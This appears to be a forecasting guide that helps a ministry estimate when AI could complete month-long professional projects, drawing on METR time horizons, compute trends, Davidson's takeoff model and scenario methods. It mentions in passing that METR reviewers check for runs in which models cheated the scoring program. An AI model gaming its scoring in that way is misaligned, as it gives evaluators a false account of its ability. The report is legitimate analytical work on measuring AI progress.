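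**Reliability** becomes harder to achieve as projects get longer. Suppose a project has 160 one-hour steps, mistakes are independent, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the project. A system that gets 99 per cent of steps right will finish only 20 per cent of its projects. To finish 80 per cent, it must get 99.86 per cent of steps right, which means making about one mistake in 700 steps. A system that still gets 1 per cent of steps wrong, but finds and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, will finish 85 per cent. A system can therefore become reliable enough either by making very few mistakes or by correcting most of them, so the team draws both routes.

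Real projects can tolerate more errors than this, because many mistakes do little harm. The Government Office sees signs that reliability is improving, but says that eliminating errors dependably remains difficult. The team would most like to know how often a system detects its own mistakes in work that can't be checked automatically, such as a legal opinion or a plan for a hospital ward, but developers publish far more about success rates.

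**Unfamiliar problems** gave the officials the most trouble. One official, asked to find a system that reached the end state without the ability to solve them, described a model trained on so many kinds of work that no ordinary occupation was new to it. Such a model would meet every part of the end state's definition and still fail at a task unlike anything in its training. General-purpose problem solving is defined by the ability to handle such tasks. Sarma and colleagues regard telling real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation (filling in between known examples) as a significant and unsolved problem for testers.

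The evidence is mixed. High scores on ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games without instructions, suggest that systems can now work out some new rules for themselves. But models do best where software can check their answers, because developers can then train them on vast numbers of attempts. The Government Office doubts that gains in mathematics and coding will easily transfer to tasks like designing an experiment. The team draws broad training and real adaptability as alternative routes and requires scenario writers to say which one occurred, because the difference would matter greatly to a ministry facing a new disease.

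**Learning after deployment** is on nearly everyone's list of missing abilities. Current systems can take in large amounts of text, and many keep a memory of past conversations or look things up in stored documents, but what they read does not normally change the underlying model. Developers change the model by retraining it, which can make it forget behaviour it had learned. For human professionals, learning on the job and retaining what they learn are almost the same thing, so it is natural to assume that a machine needs both.

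The end state requires only that the system remember in the fourth week what it found out in the first, and the system may read whatever a new employee would receive. A good set of searchable notes might be enough, so the team marks retention within a project as necessary and continual learning as one way to achieve it. That would change if the end state covered a year or more. There is still no test of whether systems that rely on notes keep improving over many projects or merely repeat what they wrote down.

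**Original ideas** may be necessary, depending on which occupations the lottery draws. Much professional work is competent rather than original, and the judges will compare the system with ordinary work from 2026. However, the system must complete at least five of the ten projects in every occupation, so drawing one research occupation could make originality necessary.

Mathematics offers the strongest evidence that machines are getting better at hard thinking. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI (2026), a technology news outlet, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score on Tier 4 was about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI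 had solved. The two scores come from different versions of the set, but the corrections alone could not explain such a large rise. Still, somebody else had chosen those problems and knew that they had answers, while a researcher also has to decide which question is worth a year of work.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, came closer to that. It gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. The study covered only two papers, the judges knew the questions intimately and may have had firm views on how to answer them, and newer models have appeared since. It is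 still a useful corrective to test scores because it separates carrying out research from producing results a specialist would accept.

**Working with people** has a narrow meaning here. In the end state, the system may ask what a professional would ask a client, so it must recognise when a brief is ambiguous, ask a sensible question and use the reply. It need not win anyone's trust over years. This ability has the least public evidence. The Government Office lists eight sources of uncertainty about AI capability, ranging from autonomy to the supply of data, and none of them concerns collaboration. Even at its lowest level for 2030, the Office assumes that AI can deal with people and services on a user's behalf, which suggests that its experts do not expect this to be the obstacle. A trial in which some clients deliberately give incomplete briefs would give the team better evidence.

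**Physical skill** is unnecessary, because the end state covers only computer projects. The team keeps it in a separate diagram for laboratory science, where it matters a great deal. Robots are becoming more general, but hardware, training data and questions of liability and safety hold them back. Even at the Government Office's highest level, where AI discovers hundreds of new drugs, clinical trials remain a bottleneck. If AI could do much of the thinking in research but little of the laboratory work, the ministry would be short of technicians and laboratory space.

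After two rounds of argument the team's diagram looks like this:

- **The end state needs all of:**
  - staying on course for a month, by **any of:**
    - one continuous run
    - short runs joined by good notes
  - few uncorrected mistakes, by **any of:**
    - making very few
    - finding and repairing most of them
  - competence in occupations drawn by lot, by **any of:**
    - training broad enough to cover them
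    - real adaptability to unfamiliar problems
  - keeping what it learns during a project, by **any of:**
    - searchable notes and documents
    - changes to the model itself
  - asking a client useful questions and using the answers
  - original ideas, if a drawn occupation requires them

The branches overlap. Good notes help with both staying on course and retention, and a system that catches its own mistakes will probably ask better questions too. One improvement could fill in several boxes at once, so the team should not treat the six boxes as independent.

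### AI that does AI research

One of the outsiders objected that the diagram omitted the most important capability, AI that can improve AI. The team applied the same test to it as to everything else. Automated research is not necessary, because human researchers with enough time could in principle build the system that the end state describes. It is an accelerator, so the team draws it at the side with arrows to the other boxes. It is still important, because if it works well, it could bring forward every date on the page.

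The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario AI 2027, describes the process as a sequence of four systems, each of which helps to build the next. The first is an automated coder, which could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. The second is an AI researcher that can also take over the rest of the work, including judging which experiments are worth running. The third at least equals the top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, and the fourth, superintelligence, far exceeds them. This order is plausible for a company that concentrates on its own research, but it depends on one large step, from excelling at AI research to excelling at nearly everything, and a system that excels at AI research might still do poor work in tax law. The ministry's end state could come before or after that step.

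Companies have begun to report how far they have automated AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, compared with under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. In the same month OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene.

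If a company does the same research as before, one step after another, but AI now completes 26 per cent of it instantly and without supervision, the work goes about 35 per cent faster, because the other 74 per cent takes as long as it did. At 90 per cent, the work goes ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from automating the last part, which is also likely to be the hardest. The calculation leaves out a lot, including AI's ability to run many more experiments in parallel than people could, which would speed up research, and shortages of computing power, which can delay work on good ideas. But it does explain why the pace of results could change only modestly even though the figure rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

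The Government Office for Science expects that fully automating research will probably require AI to master tasks whose results are hard to check and to produce original insights. Without those abilities, human decisions would become the slowest step in an otherwise automated laboratory. So although original ideas were optional for the end state, they matter a great deal for how soon it comes. The three levels for 2030 also differ in how far AI automates research. At the lowest level, AI speeds up research without fully automating it. At the middle level, it automates a large share, but returns diminish as computing power and good data run short. Each generation of AI rapidly improves the next only at the highest level.

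Self-reported figures have limits beyond the temptation to exaggerate. Sarma and colleagues observe that companies do not release the most informative records, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes. They add that more automation does not guarantee faster progress, because a company may need it just to maintain its present pace as research gets harder. People also misjudge their own speed. In a controlled trial by METR, cited by Sarma and colleagues, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the trial provides little evidence about how fast programmers work now, but there is no reason to suppose that they have become better at judging their own speed.

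The team treats the 26 per cent figure as good evidence of an increase, but not of the exact level. Anthropic presumably applied similar ratings in February and August, so the rise is probably real. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would score 15 or 40 per cent on the same scale.

### Do present methods lead there?

Experts disagree much more about whether anyone knows how to build such a system than about what it must be able to do. Today's leading systems are large neural networks, and for more than a decade developers have improved them largely by adding computing power and data. Some researchers think more of both, with incremental improvements, will be enough, while others think at least one new idea is missing. Sarma and colleagues call this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting.

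The case for present methods is that performance has improved along fairly smooth curves as developers have increased computing power and data over several orders of magnitude, and the resulting systems have become competent in fields as different as medicine and programming. There is no reason in principle why this improvement must stop at a particular size. The strongest worry is the supply of training data. One estimate is that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Images, artificially generated data and simulated practice might fill the gap, and the Government Office for Science thinks they may be sufficient until 2030.

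Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, argues that today's kind of language model cannot reach human-level intelligence. These models generate text one piece at a time and, in his view, lack a model of the world, sensory contact with it, and the ability to plan. He proposes a design that would learn by observation to predict abstract descriptions of the world instead of the next word. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

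A planner can test only part of LeCun's argument. Researchers may argue for years about whether a system contains a world model, but a planner can observe whether it can plan a month's work. If a language model completes the ministry's 200 projects, the end state has arrived, whether or not the model contains a world model. If such models stall at a few days' work despite far more computing power, LeCun's explanation becomes much more plausible. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching what happens when training runs cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so the informative result is whether the improvement extends to new types of problem and to long chains of reasoning.

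They sort expert opinion into four positions, each of which changes the ministry's diagram in a different place.

The scaling maximalists, who expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, need no box for a new method. Below the six abilities, they would put enough chips, electricity, money and data as inputs, joined by an "all of" link because a shortage of any one would delay everything above it. The accelerator has a strong effect in this version because AI that writes code and runs experiments can work directly on existing methods.

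Among those who think AGI requires a paradigm shift, people with shorter timelines expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. They accept the present foundations but add a layer of targeted inventions between the inputs and some of the abilities. For example, better memory might make retention possible, and a way to reward good work that no computer can check might make original ideas possible. Any of several inventions could enable each ability, so most links in this layer are "any of" links. Progress would probably be uneven, with one ability advancing quickly while a related one hardly improves.

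For the more sceptical advocates of a paradigm shift, whose timelines run to the 2050s or later, nearly everything depends on a single box marked "new paradigm", which nobody can date. Some of them add that present systems may be unable to make the conceptual leap that would produce their successors, in which case people would have to make it. That would weaken automated research as an accelerator, because its arrow would reach every box except "new paradigm", the most important one. FrontierMath is some evidence against this view, and the rejected NeurIPS papers are some evidence for it, but neither comes close to settling it.

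The economic sceptics may agree with any of the other groups about when a capable system will exist, but they expect regulation, reorganisation and the physical economy to delay its effects until the 2040s or later. Their boxes therefore go above the end state, between capability and the ministry's separate threshold for transformation. A planner who counted them as believers in distant AGI would put the delay before capability and wrongly conclude that the unit for testing AI systems could wait.

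The officials would probably vote four to two for scaling, but they decide not to vote on which position is right. The six abilities follow from the end state and stay the same whichever method produces them, so the team keeps one upper diagram and draws three versions of the lower part. It puts the economic sceptics' boxes on a separate sheet that can go on top of any of the three.

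## Turning trends into dates

The ministry team's diagram lists what the end state requires but gives no dates. For most of these requirements, nobody has measured progress for long enough to draw a trend. The exception is long unaided work, where simple arithmetic can extend the trend to a month-long task. It is harder to decide how much to trust the resulting date, which can shift by several years depending on where the trend starts and what it measures.

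### Inputs and outputs

Input trends track what developers put into AI: computing power, money, electricity, data and better methods. Output trends track what the resulting systems can do. Inputs are easier to project, because companies order chips and build data centres years ahead. Sarma and colleagues think computing trends are useful for prediction, since they follow from the economics of hardware, and that investment trends are too, since investors are betting their own money. But nobody knows how much computing power a given ability requires.

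Epoch AI produced the most widely used estimates of input growth, mostly in 2024. The estimates are better read as long-run averages than as this year's rates.

| Input | Approximate trend | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times more each year | Shortages of chips, money or power |
| Cost of those runs | 2.4 times more each year | Revenue that fails to keep up |
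| Electricity for one run | Doubles each year | Slow grid connections and permits |
| Algorithmic efficiency | A given result needs about a third of the computing power a year later; the plausible range is roughly a half to a fifth | Ideas that get harder to find, or too little computing power to test them |
| High-quality public text | Runs out between 2026 and 2032 | Artificial data and simulated practice might replace it |

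The growth in cost will be hard to sustain for long. At the current rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $80 billion in five years, and its funders would have to expect to earn that back. Governments or companies could also deliberately slow the growth of inputs.

The broadest output measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale by estimating how hard each test is and how able each model is. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. A point on this scale has no everyday meaning, so a planner needs a second measure to translate scores into something like "can do a month's work".

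### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced that measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Using a 50 per cent success rate, it put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, at around 50 minutes. It also found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

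METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as fast as they can. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow person cannot distort much. The model then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

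p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. For an 80 per cent chance, (t/h)^b has to equal one quarter, so the 80 per cent horizon is always shorter, and a shallow curve makes it much shorter.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* sets out the values from METR's data file, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

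| Model | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Between the two Claude models, the 50 per cent horizon grew 2.4-fold, while the 80 per cent horizon grew only 1.4-fold. The formula's b fell from about 0.77 to 0.60. The newer model could sometimes do much longer tasks, but it was not much more reliable on short ones. The intervals are wide enough that this difference could be chance, and METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates over a longer period.

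In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes the fair objection that a 50 per cent bar does not measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99 per cent success gives a horizon of about 19 seconds, but that number is unreliable because the curve has little data at that end. METR explains that a proper 99 per cent figure would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Even so, a planner who needs dependable work should start from the 80 per cent horizon, and the ministry's end state requires 80 per cent success.

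A horizon measures how hard a task is for people, though it is often misread as the length of time an AI system can work alone. The system usually finishes much sooner than people do. Its chance of success also varies among tasks near the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

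The human times also come from people new to the project, and a colleague who already knows the code might be several times faster. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the graph shows almost nothing of substance, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small, biased sample of its own peers. Those faults make the hours hard to interpret, but they distort the trend much less, provided they affect old and new models alike.

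### Why it fails above 16 hours

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those 31; the other times are estimates. When a model solves nearly all the long tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50 per cent beyond the hardest of them, at a point that depends on small chance variations in the data. A school arithmetic test given to adults has the same problem, because it can show that they are better than the children but not by how much. Lee (2026) makes this point about the missing upper bound in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

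Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, but having two people attempt each of fifty month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of one person's work.

METR has begun to use much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on MIT Technology Review. The tasks are part of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

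### Three doubling times from one graph

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives three doubling times for the 50 per cent horizon: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Moving the starting year from 2019 to 2024 therefore more than halves the estimate. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper.

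The 89-day figure is the least secure, because it rests on the fewest models and METR published no confidence interval for it. In March 2026 METR also corrected a fitting error that had inflated some recent values. Most later estimates are nearer four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, put the doubling time of the 80 per cent horizon at 4.2 months in May 2026. The capabilities index gives a similar result. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. This is only a consistency check, since the rule comes from METR's data.

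*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard for a model. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Several of the models behind the 89-day rate passed through that easier range, which is another reason to expect slower doublings.

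### The ministry's calculation

The team in the invented example wants to know when the 80 per cent horizon will reach a working month. It counts a month as 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year, which is close enough to the 160 hours in its end state. It starts from 3.1 hours in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Growing from 3.1 to 167 hours takes log₂(167/3.1), or about 5.75, doublings. These take 17 months at 89 days per doubling, 23 months at four months per doubling, and 40 months at seven months per doubling.

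The starting point is uncertain. Naam estimates the same model's horizon at about 4 hours, which would bring the dates forward by one to three months. If the horizon were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the dates would move by three and a half to eight and a half months. The growth rate is also uncertain, because METR fitted the 89-day rate to 50 per cent horizons and the team is applying it to an 80 per cent one. This would not matter if both horizons grew at the same rate, but the latest models give some reason to doubt that they do.

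These dates are for software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different starting points. It expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The end state uses 20 randomly chosen occupations, so the team repeats the calculation for a hypothetical occupation whose horizon is a hundredth of the software figure. A third row starts from Naam's estimate for real research tasks inside OpenAI.

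| Starting point | Doublings needed | 89 days each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests, 3.1 hours, May 2026 | 5.75 | October 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| Invented occupation, 1.9 minutes, May 2026 | 12.4 | May 2029 | June 2030 | August 2033 |
| Real research tasks, 16 minutes, October 2026 | 9.3 | January 2029 | November 2029 | March 2032 |

The minister's planning period ends in 2032, and only two of the nine dates fall in that year or later. But each date is for only one necessary capability, staying on course for a month. The end state could not come before the date for the slowest of the 20 occupations, or before every other box in the diagram was full. The team therefore writes "not before" in front of every date it takes from the table.

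### Flat or rising at OpenAI?

OpenAI has published monthly success rates for AI agents on its researchers' own tasks, which are a better guide to useful work than benchmarks. The November edition of its *Research acceleration* reports that, between March and October, unaided success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In an earlier post, from September 2026, the technology writer Naam had read the figures from January to July as flat.

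Naam stands by his main argument and cites the 80 per cent horizon as evidence. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he puts that horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI. For Google, which released similar data, he gives nine minutes. Estimates converted from the ECI to METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

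These claims are compatible. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's four figures puts the 50 per cent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80 per cent horizon barely grows, from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is crude because it extrapolates to tasks much shorter than those behind OpenAI's figures. But it suggests, as do METR's figures for the two Claude models, that agents are succeeding more often on long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

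That makes the third row of the table optimistic. If the 80 per cent horizon on real tasks doubles only once in 18 months, nine doublings would take until about 2040. Seven months of data from one company cannot establish such a rate, and results varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Still, the figures are strong evidence against applying a benchmark date directly to a workplace.

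### Davidson's model: from computing power to takeoff

Extending a trend line assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it at the same pace. AI that does AI research could break that assumption. Tom Davidson (2023), then at Open Philanthropy, modeled how this could happen. His report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, works through four steps.

Turning trends into dates begins with effective compute, which is the physical computing power used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing power grows 4.5-fold in a year and efficiency grows 2.8-fold, effective compute grows almost 13-fold.

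The next step is to estimate how much effective compute it would take to train a system that could perform every cognitive task. Davidson's central guess was 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2022. Nobody can check this number, and it strongly affects the date. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a requirement a thousand times larger delays the date by about 2.7 years.

Davidson then asks how much less effective compute partial automation needs than full automation. He defines partial automation as automating 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. His central guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as partial automation. With steady growth, AI would cross that gap in about 3.6 years. A smaller gap means a faster takeoff, regardless of when it begins.

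The last step adds feedback. AI that can perform 20 per cent of tasks earns money that pays for more chips, and it does some of the research that improves chips and algorithms. Effective compute therefore grows faster while AI is crossing the gap. If efficiency improved at twice its usual speed throughout, the crossing would take about 2.6 years instead of 3.6. The time falls by less than half because better algorithms do not speed up the construction of chip factories. Davidson's own median estimate for the crossing was about three years.

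The model is valuable because it separates when takeoff starts from how long it lasts, and a ministry needs to plan for both. Its weakness is that the two most important inputs, the requirement and the gap, are guesses spanning many orders of magnitude. It also doesn't allow for the possibility that progress depends on something not yet invented, so anyone who believes a new paradigm is needed will reject the model at the second step.

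### How strong is the feedback?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers the best evidence so far, although only part of it is public. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the findings. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range is wider, from 1.3 to 3. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI but stresses that this share is very uncertain.

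People still lead most of Anthropic's research. Its staff told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assisting them, so research can speed up more than the automated share of the work would suggest.

Cotra estimates how large that assistance must be in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Algorithms are only one part of effective compute, so doubling the pace of overall progress requires them to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast; she uses a range of 2 to 3. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so going 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she settles on about 10 times as much labour.

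Anthropic's employees estimated a factor of 12 in informal polls, and Cotra notes that this agrees with her own figure. The agreement is weak support, because METR gave those polls very little weight and her figure depends on a simple model with several assumed values.

There are good reasons to discount METR's figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI similarly cautions that the measures on which it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics.

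Naam thinks much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with competitors, and he cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR, which saw the internal figures, is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement without the removed evidence. Nor do the models on sale help much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that anyone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI.)

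Research can double in speed without continuing to accelerate by itself. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI software lets a company do twice as much research. If the next doubling needs 2.5 times as much research as the last, it will take 25 per cent longer, and progress will slow unless the company adds people or chips. If it needs only 1.5 times as much, it will take 25 per cent less time, and each later doubling will take 25 per cent less time than the one before. The feedback is self-sustaining only in the second case. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that it had not yet reached that point. METR's later finding is consistent with this, because a company can double its speed before reaching that point. METR reported no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but said that it had little confidence in this conclusion.

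### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project's timelines model includes the same feedback loop as Davidson's but starts from a measured ability. It extrapolates METR's time horizon to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, then estimates how quickly AI will acquire the "research taste" to choose experiments well. After that, automated research drives progress in the model. This approach avoids Davidson's unverifiable requirement, but it is subject to every weakness of the time horizon, including the difficulty of generalizing from tidy software tasks to real work.

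In April 2026 the project was using a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. It made a much larger revision in November, which Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had expected a superhuman AI researcher in about 2030. He and his co-authors now expect one in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. They estimate that, if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario.

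Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the same project had given an acceleration like this only about a 4 per cent chance. But the largest single reason for the three-year shift was METR's assessment of one company, and most of the assessment's key evidence had been removed. Mowshowitz, who expects very rapid progress, puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent.

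The ministry team borrows only the idea of feedback from the two models. It applies this to its own table by assuming that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, starting from four months. The software date then comes after 18 months instead of 23, and the date for real research tasks after 25 months instead of 37. If each doubling takes 10 per cent longer than the last, the dates come after 29 and 57 months. Dates that require more doublings depend more on whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

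### Checks on an extrapolation

The quickest check is to hide the most recent year of data and see whether the method would have predicted it. In February 2025 the best horizon was about 50 minutes. At seven months per doubling, it should have reached 2.7 hours a year later. METR measured 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the prediction.

Extrapolations for other abilities have also proved too slow. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* examines the time horizon for tasks that a model must solve without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same team's median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra, released in September 2026, probably had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

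A planner should next check that the trend and the target measure the same thing. If the trend tracks 50 per cent success on software tests and the target is 80 per cent success in tax law, they are different quantities. The target should also be close to the measured range. METR considers its results unreliable beyond 16 hours, and a target of one working month, or 167 hours, is more than ten times that.

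Planners should also check whether the inputs behind a trend can keep growing, especially for slow dates, which depend on them more than fast dates do. For the trend to continue until September 2029, the largest training runs might have to cost about 19 times as much as in May 2026. If investors cut funding in 2028, the fast date would already have passed, but the slow date would move later.

It also helps to trace every forecast to its evidence. In November 2026, Cotra, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project all published shorter timelines or stronger warnings that drew on the same METR assessment. A team that treated these as three independent pieces of evidence would be counting that assessment three times.

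Finally, the extrapolation should yield a prediction that the planner can check soon. At the ministry's three rates, the 80 per cent horizon on software tasks would reach about 10, 25 or 53 hours by May 2027. Those values are far enough apart to tell which rate is closest, if someone has timed people on enough tasks of that length by then.

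## Building a set of contrasting scenarios

The ministry's extrapolations produced nine dates for a single capability, running from October 2027 to August 2033. The minister can't tell from a date alone who will own the system, whether the country's universities will have access to it, or whether they will want it. Her three proposals depend on those questions at least as much as on the date, so the officials need a handful of contrasting scenarios to plan against. They also need a way to choose the scenarios so that they don't just write up what the most confident of the six already expects.

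### Choosing the uncertainties

*Advanced AI Possible Futures* explains how the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, narrowed 25 uncertain factors in AI's future to nine. Each factor first had to matter to a decision, meaning that a change in it would lead somebody to redirect billions in investment, reshape an international agreement or set different research priorities. CFG then looked at where each factor sat in the chain of cause and effect. It dropped job losses because they result largely from how well AI systems work on their own, which other factors on the list already partly covered. It dropped a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because a blockade would matter mainly as a cause, through its effect on chip supply and on the rivalry between the United States and China. The nine remaining factors could vary more or less independently, so each added something to the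 set.

People can reasonably disagree about cause and effect, though. Unlike CFG, the UK's Government Office for Science made labour displacement a separate uncertainty in its 2026 scenarios. Both choices make sense, because CFG was writing for people who govern advanced AI, while the UK scenarios have to serve every department, including the Treasury.

In the invented example, the officials test each candidate by changing it while holding the rest fixed, and asking whether their ranking of the three proposals would change. One of CFG's original factors was whether the public comes to regard AI systems as conscious. This might matter enormously, but it would not help the minister decide whether to build a computing centre. The number of doctoral students who will graduate before 2031 affects the proposals, but it is nearly fixed already. The ministry chooses its own budget, so the officials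 don't treat it as an uncertainty. For the same reason, the Government Office leaves UK policy out of its scenarios, which lets departments test policies against them.

Four candidates remain: how fast AI progresses, whether progress comes from current methods or a new one, how widely people adopt AI, and how much the leading countries cooperate.

### Two axes, four boxes

The quickest method is to take the two most important uncertainties, give each two extremes and draw a grid. With AI progress on one axis and adoption on the other, the officials can produce four scenarios in ten minutes and still remember them a month later. They also have to describe the combination nobody had thought about, which here is very capable AI that hardly anyone uses.

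The grid's weakness is that it leaves open everything that isn't on an axis. The officials still have to decide, for example, whether countries cooperate in each box. People tend to group good outcomes together, so a grid easily turns into a utopia, a disaster and two muddled scenarios in between. Axes that move together make this worse. If one were AI's ability at research and the other the share of research that AI does, two of the four boxes would be nearly empty. Even two relevant axes may not help anyone decide what to do, as Wack found with his first grid at Shell's French company.

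A grid works best in a short meeting about a decision that depends on only two factors. The ministry's decision involves more than two, because the value of doctoral training depends partly on where progress comes from, and the need for a national testing unit depends on cooperation.

### Counting combinations

Morphological analysis can handle more uncertainties, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Ten uncertainties with five values each give 9,765,625 (5¹⁰) combinations, which would take 113 days to judge at one per second without a break.

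Analysts therefore compare values two at a time. Ten uncertainties with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 judgements. At a minute each, these take about 19 hours. If two values cannot coexist, analysts can discard every scenario that contains both, which is 390,625 scenarios in this example.

The number of combinations left depends heavily on how strict the judges are. If they forbid a tenth of the 1,125 pairs, scattered at random, about 85,000 combinations should remain. If they forbid a fifth, only about 425 should. Two careful groups could easily differ by that much, so a small number of remaining combinations is not in itself evidence that the others were impossible.

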